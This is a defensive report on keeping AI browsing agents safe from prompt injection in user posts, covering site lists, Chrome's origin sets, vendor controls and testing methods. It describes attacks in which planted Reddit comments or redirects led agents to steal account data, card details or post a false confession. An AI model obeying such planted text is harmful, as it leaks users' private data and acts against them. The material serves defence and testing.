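A blocklist leaves the agent free to open every other site, so it rarely gets in the way of a task. The vendor can also update it for everyone at once. In *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), a post about an early preview of Edge's agent, Microsoft said it could update the agent's global blocklist within hours. Blocklists work well against known addresses such as Reddit's, which a company can block in a line or two, because Reddit won't move to a new domain to avoid the rule. They are less effective against a malicious site, whose owner can switch domains for a few dollars.

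An allowlist forces an attacker to get text onto an approved site. Vardanyan recommends strict allowlists for agents in production. For example, an agent that copies data from a customer database into Salesforce should be able to reach only those two sites. The harness has to enforce the list by refusing to load anything else, because planted text can override an instruction telling the model to stay on certain sites.

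The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) classifies site lists as input guardrails, which keep malicious text away from the model. An allowlist can also prevent an agent from sending data out. In the experiments in *Silent Egress* (2026), allowing only approved domains stopped agents from sending any data to clearly external domains, although attackers can sometimes route data through an approved site.

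To write an allowlist, somebody has to know in advance which sites the agent will need. This is easy when the agent only looks up customer records, but hard for open-ended research, where the useful page may be on a site that nobody in the company has heard of.

Asking the user about each new site avoids this problem, because the user knows the task and can refuse an unrelated address. But the user can't tell from a request to open reddit.com what the comments on the page contain, so asking mainly helps the user catch unfamiliar addresses. Questions also interrupt the work, and *Silent Egress* concludes that asking for approval of every network request doesn't scale. Asking once per site is much less burdensome, though a long research task can still require many questions.

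The remaining option is to draw up a new list for every task. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that in the extension's older side panel, if the user has chosen to approve actions manually, Claude writes a plan that lists the websites for the task, and the user approves it before work starts. Any other website needs a new approval. The newer side panel, which runs as a session of Anthropic's Cowork product, doesn't produce a plan. By default, Claude checks each action for safety as it works.

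A task list selects sites for relevance rather than safety. Microsoft illustrates Edge's relevance check with a task that pauses because en.wikipedia.org "might not be related to this action". The task presumably didn't need Wikipedia, however reputable the site may be. Reddit easily passes a relevance check when someone is shopping for headphones, but anyone with an account can post text there that the agent may read.

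### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google's version of the task list is the most detailed one in public. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it Agent Origin Sets and describes a design that works like this:

1. The user gives the agent a task. The planner, the Gemini model that selects the agent's actions, proposes origins to use.
2. A separate gating function decides which of those origins are relevant to the task. It never receives web content, so an attacker can't address it directly through a page.
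3. Chrome puts each approved origin into one of two sets. The agent may read content from a read-only origin. On a read-writable origin, it may also click and type.
4. When a page contains frames from other origins, as many advertisements do, Chrome hides those frames from the model unless their origins are on the list.
5. If the planner wants to open an origin that isn't in the readable set, another check comes first. A variant of Google's User Alignment Critic, a model that sees only a description of the proposed action, decides whether the origin is relevant. The same critic checks a page that tries to move the browser to a new origin by itself.
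6. If the model has written a web address itself, Chrome opens it only if it is a known public address. This is because an address can carry private data out, as in Trail of Bits' test.

The user doesn't choose the sets directly but can share open pages with the agent. The planner still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin.

The two sets limit where data can go, because the agent can pass on only what it reads from approved origins, and only to writable ones. For example, a user might be signed in to 20 sites. An unrestricted agent could carry data from any of them to any other, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 possible routes. If a task has R readable origins and W of those are also writable, the number of routes between different origins is

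W × (R − 1)

With four readable origins and one writable one, there are three.

The complete design should stop the theft in Brave's attack on Comet at two points. The user had asked for a summary of a Reddit page, which doesn't require opening the Perplexity account page or Gmail, so the gating function should not admit them. If it admitted them by mistake, Reddit would still be read-only, so the agent couldn't post the stolen code as a reply. The critic's check on pages that move the browser should also help against LayerX's attack, which relied on a redirect to GitHub.

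Chrome didn't launch with the complete design. Parker writes that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it had no separate limit on what the agent could read. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an August post for business customers, says that Chrome limits agents to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" but doesn't mention the two sets. Google hasn't published how often the gating function makes mistakes. An attacker might be able to get a malicious site admitted by giving it a name that fits the task, such as one that sounds like a headphone review site.

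Origin sets also don't block injections in comments on a page that the task needs. If the user asks what Reddit users think of a pair of headphones, the readable set includes Reddit, and the agent can read every comment on the page. Parker lists user reviews among the places where injections can appear. Chrome relies on other protections there, including a classifier that scans each page for planted instructions.

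### What vendors let customers control

The products differ most in how they treat a site that nobody has listed.

| Product | Unlisted sites | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Open, apart from some blocked categories, subject to the user's approval mode | Users approve sites. Administrators can set an allowlist and a blocklist that users can't override |
| Copilot in Edge, personal accounts | Open, apart from some blocked categories. Copilot may ask about a site that seems unrelated | Users can list sites that Copilot must never visit |
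| Copilot in Edge for Business | Refused | Administrators |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser, built-in browser and Chrome extension | ChatGPT asks first | Users can allow or block single sites, or turn the questions off |
| OpenAI's browser tools in an Enterprise workspace | The administrator chooses between allowing and blocking | Administrators |
| Gemini's auto browse in Chrome | The gating function decides | Administrators have policies for allowed and blocked addresses |

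Anthropic tells administrators to start with a restrictive allowlist and expand it as they become comfortable with the extension. For a pilot, it also suggests limiting which employees can install the extension. The allowlist also applies to the browser built into the Claude desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address into that browser, the page still opens, but Claude can't use its tools there.

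Anthropic's advice to avoid sites with user-generated content from unknown sources is guidance for users, and the extension doesn't enforce it. On the same help page, Anthropic names only two categories that Claude can't open, adult content and known pirated content. It also says that Claude asks before opening financial sites. A company that wants to follow the advice has to apply it through its own site lists.

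Microsoft is stricter with businesses than with individuals. According to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, the feature isn't available until an administrator adds something to the allowlist, and blocked sites take precedence over allowed ones. An administrator can also turn on a ready-made list of sites commonly used for work. It would be sensible to check that list for forums first, because Microsoft describes the sites as commonly used, not as free of user-generated content. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) recommends starting with a short list.

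Microsoft seems to have relaxed its approach for personal accounts. The October 2025 preview could open only sites on a curated list unless the user approved others, and a stricter mode required approval for every site. Microsoft's current support page doesn't mention the curated list, but describes blocklists for high-risk sites, such as those with adult content or gambling.

OpenAI's products have changed since the advice to use Atlas in logged-out mode. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved its functions to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. For public pages, OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the desktop app's built-in browser over the extension. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, this browser doesn't use the cookies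 or signed-in sessions from the user's Chrome profile. It therefore works much like logged-out mode unless the user signs in to a site there.

In the cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, the user can replace the questions with automatic approval. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT then reviews each address and asks the user only if it seems unsafe. This review may catch a fake bank login page, but Reddit's address will look safe whatever the comments contain. OpenAI also offers a setting that allows every website, but advises against using it.

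Enterprise customers have much finer controls, which OpenAI announced with *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that an administrator sets the default to Allow or Block and adds exceptions. Uploads and downloads have separate permissions for each site, and if several rules match, Block takes precedence. An employee's ordinary approval of a site lasts for one message or one conversation, and the administrator can stop employees from saving permanent ones. An employee's approval cannot override the administrator's restrictions.

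Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists the two address policies in the table but adds that auto browse isn't yet available to managed users. Berschadski's later post describes employees using auto browse, so that note may be out of date.

None of these companies lists Reddit as blocked by default in its public guidance on site access. Anthropic and Microsoft name categories of blocked sites, but these have little to do with who can add content to a page. An agent may still fail to open Reddit, because websites can block automated browsers. OpenAI notes that these restrictions come from the website, not ChatGPT. A company that wants to keep its agents off Reddit shouldn't rely on Reddit to block them.

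### Lawrence's objection to lists of good sites

Eric Lawrence works on SmartScreen, the Microsoft service that warns Edge users about dangerous sites, so people ask whether it could also protect agents. In *AI Injection Attacks*, a September 2025 post on the personal blog text/plain, Lawrence argues that neither kind of list can keep agents safe.

SmartScreen blocks sites it finds spreading malware or running phishing and tech scams. Lawrence calls this "wildly insufficient" for agents. New bad sites appear every second, and SmartScreen probably wouldn't recognise a site that attacked only AI agents.

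An allowlist is hard to build because nobody has a list of trustworthy sites. The closest thing SmartScreen has is a list of high-traffic sites that are unlikely to be sources of phishing, malware or tech scams, but that list wasn't designed to identify sites that are safe for agents. Many well-known sites carry comments, advertisements and snippets of text from elsewhere, so even if every site on an allowlist belonged to an honest company, the sites would still contain plenty of text by strangers.

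The lack of a general list of trustworthy sites matters less to a company with a narrow task, because the company only has to identify what the task requires, such as its own customer database. A vendor that wants one list for all its users has a much harder job. OpenAI's coding agent, for example, comes with a ready-made allowlist for software development. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the list includes popular sites for source control (storing and sharing code). Anyone can publish on many such sites.

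A company's list of permitted sites reduces the number of people who can reach the agent, though Lawrence is right that known sites, including those on such a list, can carry strangers' text. Without a list, anybody who can put a page online might reach the agent. If it can open only a shop and a few manufacturers' websites, the possible attackers are those companies' staff, intruders, and people who can post reviews or listings there. Most of the reduction disappears if the company adds Reddit, since anyone can open an account. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to its safety, because ten sites without user posts can easily be safer than one forum.

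An allowlist that includes Reddit can still block attacks that need the attacker's own website. It would have prevented the theft of card details in Li and colleagues' attack if it left out the website for their invented refrigerator. It would not have stopped Brave's attack if it also included Perplexity and Gmail.

Nikolić and colleagues similarly suggest combining their defence, which hides outsiders' text on a page, with an allowlist of trusted domains. They assume the site's owner is honest, because a malicious site can do harm as soon as it loads. For unknown pages, they suggest falling back on less certain methods, such as detecting injections.

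### Rules for domains, paths and page elements

All the vendors' controls work on whole sites, which is simple but crude, since a rule that allows a shop also allows its reviews. The products also match addresses differently. An Edge rule for a domain covers its subdomains. OpenAI's rules are for origins, so a rule for https://www.reddit.com wouldn't cover old.reddit.com, a separate host that shows the same posts, unless the administrator used a pattern that includes both. A forgotten host is only an inconvenience if the default is Block, but if the default is Allow, the agent can still reach the site through it.

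A path is the part of a web address after the host name, such as /r/headphones. Path rules could be useful on Reddit. An allowlist of a few well-moderated subreddits would exclude the ones that marketers set up for themselves, such as the four that Tousseyn's company created. It would still let in comments from anyone who posts on an approved subreddit. Path rules are less useful on a shop's site, where the reviews often appear on the same page as the price.

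Current products mostly don't support path rules. Microsoft's *Browsing with Copilot Blocked URLs* states that Edge ignores any path in a pattern, so trying to block only a shop's review section would block the entire shop. If Edge's allowlist works the same way, adding one subreddit would allow all of Reddit, which is a worse mistake because no failed task would reveal it. In Chrome, a pattern with a path is invalid in a policy that expects an origin, according to Google's *Enterprise policy URL pattern format*. Google's *Allow or block access to websites* describes Chrome's general lists as suitable for basic management and recommends a filtering proxy or an extension for administrators who need more.

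Rules for page elements can separate a shop's price from a stranger's review on the same page, but most agents have no such rules. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes a permission system for agents, points out that an agent needing to check one calendar entry receives the whole page, including all the other entries.

Nikolić and colleagues use CSS selectors, patterns that pick out parts of a page by their HTML tags and labels. The selector ".post-content", for example, could match every user post on a forum. The researchers needed only 15 to 30 selectors per site to cover everything that outsiders can write on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.

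They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the selectors. To protect it from planted text, they removed all text from the page, leaving only its structure. On Reddit, it found every group of untrusted elements and wrongly marked very few others. It missed about 7% of the groups on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab, and one missed group is enough for an attacker.

In tests on custom websites, hiding text written by outsiders raised the median cost per task by between 5% and 84%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Some of these tasks required information from the hidden text, which the agents could get only through a separate, restricted model. Without such a model, hiding users' text on Reddit comes close to blocking the site, because users wrote almost everything of interest in a thread.

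Prismata, the defence by Villa, Tan and colleagues, sets its element rules separately for each task. A model that is given only the user's request determines which kinds of content the task needs. Cancelling a subscription, for instance, needs no user posts, so Prismata removes them. If a task does need user posts, the agent can read them but can't click on anything inside them. Another model then determines whether the task requires each button or link.

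This model receives only the button's own text and the elements that contain it, so an attacker would have to get text into one of those elements to influence the decision. Villa, Tan and colleagues found that, of 90,408 pieces of text written by outsiders on real pages, only 1.2% were inside such an element.

Prismata cut the average success rate of three pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise do. Pop-ups are easier to defend against than a well-written comment, because few tasks need pop-ups. Prismata works only on text, not on screenshots.

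### A site policy for the headphone comparison

The company whose staff run headphone comparisons might want the agent to read reviews and Reddit threads but leave the buying to employees. Of the four kinds of site the task needs, only the shop requires the agent to type or click much.

| Site | Where strangers can write | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Reviews, questions, other sellers' listings | Read, search and filter |
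| The manufacturers' websites | Usually nowhere, sometimes in reviews or support forums | Read |
| Reddit | Almost everywhere | Read |
| YouTube | Titles, descriptions and comments | Read |
| Email, banking, shared files and internal systems | Incoming messages and shared documents | Nothing |
| All other sites | Unknown | Nothing, unless an administrator adds the site |

The rest of the policy could be as follows:

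1. The agent works in a separate browser profile with no signed-in accounts, saved passwords, payment cards or access to local files. Most products can't mark a site as read-only, so being signed out is what keeps the agent from posting on Reddit or YouTube. It also means that an attack like Brave's would find no inbox to read.
2. The administrator sets the default to Block and allows only the sites in the first four rows, by host name. The harness or the browser enforces this, not the model's instructions.
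3. The administrator also blocks email, banking, shared files and internal systems by name, although the default already covers them. Where Block takes precedence, as in OpenAI's and Microsoft's business controls, a careless exception added later can't let them in.
4. One named member of the security team approves new sites, with a deputy for absences. The request must explain why the task needs the site and who can write there. An employee who can't wait can open the page in person.
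5. The agent takes prices and specifications from the shop or the manufacturer, and uses Reddit and YouTube only for opinions. The site list can't stop a commenter from claiming a 90-hour battery life, but under this rule the agent has to get the figure from the manufacturer.
6. Buying the headphones is a separate task with its own list, which contains only the shop. It starts in a new session that receives the name of the chosen model and nothing else from the comparison, because text planted on Reddit could still be in the old session's history. The shop's page still contains reviews, so the employee checks the order and pays.

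## How user posts still reach an agent with restricted access

If the company that compares headphones decided to block Reddit after all, its agents would probably still read some of what Reddit users write. A site rule applies to addresses, and text from Reddit users can also appear at addresses that the rule allows. It can reach the agents most easily through search results.

### Search snippets

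A typical agent finds and reads pages in five steps:

1. The model writes a query, and the harness sends it to a search service.
2. The service returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a search snippet.
3. The harness passes the whole list to the model.
4. The model selects a result to open.
5. The harness checks that address against the site rules and fetches the page if they allow it.

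A block on opening Reddit takes effect at step 5, after the model has read the Reddit snippets at step 3. If three of ten results are Reddit threads with 25-word snippets, the model has read about 75 words by Reddit users without opening a thread. The planted advertisements in the Cornell study were only about 13 words long, so even this small amount of text could contain one.

The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested couldn't open Reddit because it blocks their simple automated requests. In the main test, they received only snippets and still named the invented products in 22% to 37% of runs. A company rule against opening reddit.com wouldn't have changed what these agents read from Reddit.

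A filter on search results works between steps 2 and 3, removing results from listed sites before the model receives them. Zhang and colleagues tested this defence by applying a blocklist of eight UGC platforms to Co-STORM's search tool, and the number of pages from those platforms fell from 2.1 per question to zero. The filter was enough because Co-STORM finds all its sources through that tool. A browsing agent can also reach Reddit by clicking a link on another page, where a search filter has no effect, so it needs both controls.

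Search results can include text from Reddit even when the user doesn't ask for it. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against several companies that copy search results describes a search for "classic movies" that returned Reddit snippets. Agents also write their own queries, often several per task, so the user may never learn what the agent searched for.

Some browsing agents search by opening Google in the browser. The snippets are then part of a page on google.com, so a rule about Reddit doesn't apply to them. The headphone policy has no search engine on its list. Adding Google would let in a few lines from almost any site in Google's index, including the sites that the policy blocks. It is safer to give the agent a search tool whose results the harness can filter. If the product searches through a tool separate from its browser, the administrator should also check whether the site rules cover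 that tool.

### Search summaries written by AI

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. In the best-known failure, which Zhang and colleagues mention, an Overview recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. An agent blocked from Reddit could still have read that advice on Google's results page.

Filtering a summary is harder than filtering a list of results. A summary may combine several pages in new words, so the harness can't cut out one site's part. The harness could discard any summary that cites a blocked site, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a page can influence an agent's answer even if the answer doesn't cite it.

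Rewriting user posts into a summary probably removes many injected instructions, because their exact wording is lost. It is much less effective against planted claims, because a summary is supposed to preserve its sources' claims.

An agent may also search through an answer engine such as Perplexity. Reddit alleges that Perplexity extracts Reddit snippets from Google's results and stores them in a database for its model to use in answers, according to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of a court ruling. If this is true, a Reddit comment can reach the agent through Google and Perplexity, and the agent's own logs would contain only a request to Perplexity.

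### Copies on other sites

A rule that restricts access to reddit.com doesn't cover an archive or a mirror (a copy of a site) on another domain. For example, Zhang and colleagues got the text for their test with full threads from Arctic Shift, an archive of Reddit posts that software can query directly.

Copies of a planted comment can also outlast the original, because a moderator who deletes it from Reddit doesn't delete the copies. In the New York case described below, the judge gave weight to Reddit's complaint about the same problem, that scraping undermines its deletion feature, which helps people talk candidly about subjects such as addiction and mental health.

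News sites quote forum posts too. 404 Media's article about the Cornell study contains the advertisement for Sol Azteca, though the surrounding text makes clear that the restaurant is invented. An agent would get no such warning from an article that quoted a Reddit user as a satisfied customer.

### Strangers' text on allowed sites

Reddit is one of many sites where outsiders can write. YouTube supplied 15% of the URLs that STORM retrieved for product comparisons and 8.5% of those for antivirus software. The agents in the study didn't watch the videos, but they could read the titles, descriptions and sometimes comments. Zhang and colleagues also cite research by Mochizuki and others, in which 7% to 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy for outsiders to change.

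Work tools have the same weakness. A supplier with permission to comment on a shared document can add text that reaches every agent that opens it, and the document's address belongs to the company's own file service.

Embedded widgets bring in text from other companies, which may provide a shop's review section or a news site's comment system. If the widget is a frame with its own origin, the browser can hide it from the model, as Chrome's Agent Origin Sets are designed to do. But if the shop's server fetches the reviews and inserts them into the page, they have the shop's origin, and no rule based on origins can separate them from the shop's own text.

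A link can redirect the browser from one address to another, as short links and advertising links routinely do. If the harness checks only the address the model selected, the agent can end up on a site that the rules block. LayerX's attack used a redirect to get from a puzzle to the user's GitHub account.

| Route | What the logs show | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Search snippets | No visit to the blocked site, but its address in the search results | A filter on search results |
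| AI search summaries | A visit to a search engine or answer engine, sometimes with the blocked site among the citations | A search tool that returns plain results |
| Copies | A visit to an archive, mirror or news site | An allowlist, except for quotations on allowed sites |
| Reviews, comments and shared documents | An ordinary visit to an allowed site | Hiding those parts of the page, or not letting outsiders write there |
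| Embedded widgets | Requests to the widget's host, or nothing unusual if the site's server inserts the text | Site rules for every frame, and hiding text that the server inserts |
| Redirects | A final address that differs from the requested one | Checking every address along the way before the model receives the page |

The team needs to record the text the model received as well as the addresses the agent visited. Searching that text for "reddit.com" and the names of subreddits finds most snippets and many quotations, but not paraphrases. These records can contain private information from the user's accounts, so the company should limit who can read them and delete them after a short time.

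### Reddit's own limits

Reddit restricts automated access too. Its robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch, has barred all crawlers from the whole site since mid-2024, though Willison (2024) noticed that Google's testing tool seemed to receive a different file. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so Reddit also uses rate limits, CAPTCHAs and software that detects unusual traffic. Its user agreement prohibits scraping without written consent.

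Companies that want posts in bulk have to use Reddit's Data API. They need Reddit's permission and a login, and must accept limits on how many requests they make and how long they keep the data. Commercial use requires a separate contract. Google and OpenAI have agreements with Reddit.

The limits affect search engines unevenly. According to a court filing described in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026), Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant lost the ability to index new Reddit conversations on July 1, 2024. Reddit had promised to keep letting the Internet Archive in but, according to the same filing, cut it off in August 2025. An agent that searches through Google is therefore likely to receive more recent Reddit posts than one that uses Bing, which may incidentally reduce the Bing agent's exposure to prompt injection.

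Reddit adopted these limits to protect its business and its legal position. Engadget's *Reddit puts AI scrapers on notice* quotes a spokesperson telling anyone who uses an automated agent on the site that "you need to talk to us". In its complaint, Reddit lists the harms as lost licensing fees, spending on fighting scrapers, damage to its reputation and users' trust, and loss of control over who uses its data and how. The list doesn't include harm to AI agents from planted comments. A company that pays for access still receives any planted comments that moderators haven't removed.

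### The lawsuits against Anthropic and Perplexity

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied posts to train Claude. Reddit made five claims under state law, including breach of contract and trespass to chattels (interference with property, here Reddit's servers). Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to San Francisco Superior Court. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) explains that this ruling decides only which court will hear the case.

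According to Rijo, Anthropic's lawyer accepted at the hearing that the user agreement permits bots to visit Reddit but not to scrape it. That distinction could matter for a browsing agent that opens a few threads for one user, but the order doesn't settle whether such an agent is visiting or scraping.

The second suit, which Reddit filed in New York in October 2025, is more relevant to snippets. The defendants are Perplexity and three companies that sell scraping tools (SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy). Reddit accuses them of bypassing SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated software out of its search results. Citing figures it subpoenaed from Google, Reddit alleges that the three scraping companies accessed about 3.1 billion results pages containing Reddit material in 13 days of July 2025.

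MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that on July 31, 2026 the judge let Reddit's main claims proceed and accepted that SearchGuard counts as an access control. Loeb & Loeb add that a civil conspiracy claim also survived, but the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims did not. The ruling doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

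SerpApi responded on August 28 with antitrust counterclaims over Reddit's separate treatment of Google. The case was still active in November, when Perplexity stopped trying to have the law firm Proskauer Rose defend it. Reddit had objected because it was a former client of the firm, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

If Reddit wins, agents could receive fewer Reddit snippets from services that resell Google's results. The agents in the Cornell study used one such service, Serper, which isn't a defendant. Reddit could also settle by selling the defendants a licence, which might give agents more Reddit text than before. A company shouldn't base its security on either outcome.

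### Testing with a harmless marker

Reddit's complaint also describes a test of whether Perplexity was getting Reddit posts through Google. Reddit created a post that only Google's crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's answers contained its text. Reddit concluded that the text must have come from scraped Google results. No court has yet ruled on that evidence, but the test's design is sound because it leaves only one likely route.

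A security team can test its own agents in much the same way:

1. Set up two small websites that the company owns. Add one to the blocklist, as a stand-in for Reddit, and allow the other.
2. Make up a different marker for each route, such as "quillomar-07", and confirm that a web search finds no other use of it. Put each marker in an ordinary sentence that contains no instruction.
3. Place the markers. For snippets, put one on the blocked site and wait until the search engine has indexed it. For the other routes, use a copy of a page, a review on the company's own test shop, a shared document, a frame from the blocked site, and a link that redirects to it.
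4. Turn the site rules off and run tasks that should lead the agent to each marker. If a marker doesn't appear in the record of the model's input, fix the test before going on.
5. Turn the rules back on and run the same tasks many times. The tasks should resemble normal work and shouldn't mention the markers.
6. Search everything the model received, including search results and the text of frames. For an agent that works from screenshots, somebody also has to check the images.
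7. Close any route that let a marker through, then test again. Repeat the test after each major update to the product.

The agent fails the test if the marker reaches the model, even if it doesn't appear in the answer. Checking only the answers would miss many of these failures. In the Cornell study's main tests, 38% to 77% of the reports left out the invented product even though the agent had retrieved the planted text, depending on the agent and the attack. Some commercial products don't give customers a record of the model's input, so the team can only check the answers, as Reddit did with Perplexity, and treat the failures it finds as a minimum.

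Several clean runs don't prove that a route is closed, because an agent may search differently each time. If a marker gets through in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is

(1 − p)^n

If the marker had a 5% chance of getting through in each run, the chance of 60 clean runs would be about 4.6%. So 60 clean runs are reasonable evidence that the marker gets through less than 5% of the time.

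The test shows which routes are open, but not how often real Reddit posts arrive through them. A new website ranks poorly in search results, so the tasks may have to be about something that only the test page discusses, such as an invented product. To measure real exposure, the team can run its normal tasks without markers and count how often text from Reddit appears in the model's input.

### Test attacks on approved sites

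The marker test shows whether text reaches the agent, but not whether the agent would obey an instruction in it. *IPI-proxy* describes an open-source tool for testing whether it would, using pages from approved domains. The agent's web traffic goes through a proxy, a program between the agent and the web. When an approved site returns a page, the proxy inserts a test injection and passes the altered copy to the agent. The site doesn't change, so no other visitor sees the injection.

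The tool comes with 820 attack texts from six published benchmarks, including WASP. It can put each one in an HTML comment, in invisible text or in an ordinary-looking paragraph, at any of six places on the page, for up to 820 × 3 × 6 = 14,760 combinations. The example settings allow 10 insertions per session, so a full run would take 1,476 sessions, and most teams would test only a sample. A separate program confirms that an attack worked by recording any request the injection causes the agent to send to a test address.

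The paper describes only the tool and gives no attack success rates, so it doesn't show how well any agent resists these injections. If a team uses the tool and its agent never contacts the test address, the agent may have resisted the injection, or it may never have received it. An agent that works from screenshots, for example, doesn't receive HTML comments or invisible text. The tracker also doesn't detect an agent that obeys the injection in some other way, such as by recommending a product.

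The proxy alters only HTML pages, and its developers leave other formats, including JSON, for future work. Search services usually send results to agents as JSON, so the proxy can't yet test the snippets that a search tool returns. A company also can't use the proxy on an agent that runs on the vendor's computers unless the vendor lets the company redirect the agent's traffic.

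## What blocking costs, and how to read user posts with fewer privileges

A company that blocks every site with user posts avoids much of the risk, but its agents lose advice from people who have, for example, owned a pair of headphones for a year. One experiment that tried to measure this loss found it to be very small, partly because of what it measured.

### The blocking experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on their 176 questions with and without a filter that removed eight UGC platforms from its search results. The averages per question were:

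| | All sources | UGC blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| UGC pages among them | 2.1 | 0 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Source diversity | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages, so it wrote each report from 18% fewer sources. The quality score still fell by only about 1%.

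A small language model called Prometheus gave the scores, grading each report for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. For source diversity, another model turned each source into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. The measure is

source diversity = 1 − the average similarity between sources

so it would be zero if all the sources were the same.

The paper's abstract nevertheless says blocking UGC degrades the reports. Zhang and colleagues argue that their measures can't detect most of the damage. The quality score mainly reflects how well the writing model combines its material, and GPT-4o-mini can write a tidy report from ten sources as easily as from twelve. The diversity measure doesn't fully capture the distinctive features of user posts, such as informal language and first-person stories. An official page about cancelling Xfinity and a customer's account of trying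 to do it cover the same subject, so removing the customer's account may hardly change the diversity score.

This argument about the measures is plausible, but it doesn't demonstrate a loss, because the numbers would be the same if user posts added little to most reports.

The experiment probably understates how much blocking would hurt agents that read whole threads. Co-STORM normally receives only a 25-word snippet from a Reddit page, so the filter removed only about two such snippets per question. The averages also combine very different topics. Co-STORM had 20 recurring UGC pages for Xfinity cancellation and none for weight-loss supplements, so most of the loss may have been in a few topics. The paper doesn't report scores by topic, and it tests blocking on only one agent.

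A better test would use questions that experienced users can answer and official pages usually don't, such as whether a headphone hinge tends to crack after a year. Those users would list the facts a good answer needs, then check reports without knowing which ones came from an agent that could read forums. The agent should receive full threads when forums are allowed and be free to use other sources when they are blocked. The checkers should also count the false statements that came from posts, because blocking might reduce them.

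Other evidence on the value of forum posts is indirect. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis of more than 4 billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited domain across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. This shows that AI search products use Reddit heavily, but not that Reddit improves their answers. Gemini Deep Research cites UGC far more often than OpenAI Deep Research, but nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of their answers to the same questions.

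The value of posts also depends on the forum. A 2024 study by Corsi and others, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that well-organised Reddit communities do more to moderate misinformation themselves, while other communities consistently upvote low-credibility content. A company loses little by blocking forums when a task needs no opinions, such as updating customer records. How much blocking would worsen product comparisons is unknown, which is a good reason to look for safer ways to read the posts.

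### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Comet met all three in Brave's attack, because it could read Gmail, the Reddit comment reached its model, and it could post a reply. Blocking Reddit removes that untrusted content. An agent that needs to read Reddit can instead run without access to private data or without a way to communicate externally.

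Willison prefers this to products that try to detect injections. Vendors often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. A later test in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. A filter called PIGuard, used with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, blocked every attack from a fixed set, but 28% succeeded after a second model rewrote them over six rounds, using only reports of which ones worked.

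Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it covers making changes as well as communicating. In Shapira and colleagues' test, Do Browser posted a false confession on Twitter without stealing anything. The trifecta doesn't cover that harm, but the Rule of Two does, because a signed-in Twitter account is a sensitive system and posting from it counts as a change.

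Meta also allows an agent to switch properties once during a session. For example, it could research on the open web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted text would stay in the session's history and could affect what the agent concludes from the internal data. Starting a new session and passing on only the result, as in the headphone policy, exposes the agent to less of the attacker's text.

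Both rules specify what a designer should remove but not how to remove it. The methods below remove different conditions for a takeover, so a company can combine them.

### Signed-out browsing and separate profiles

In Brave's attack, a signed-out agent could still have read the comment and tried to obey it, but the Perplexity account page would have shown no email address and Gmail would have shown a login form. Meta recommends running a web-browsing research assistant this way, in a restricted environment with no existing session data and little private information beyond the user's first request.

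A separate browser profile has its own cookies, history and saved passwords, so it can keep the agent away from the user's accounts even if the user stays signed in elsewhere. Chaikin and Sahib suggest separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing clearly enough that users can't enter it by accident. They ask why an agent should have access to email and every site the user is signed in to just to summarise Reddit discussions.

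The drawback is that the agent can't use anything behind a login, such as order history, member prices or private forums. Some companies will want to give the profile its own account, which should be able to do only what the task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

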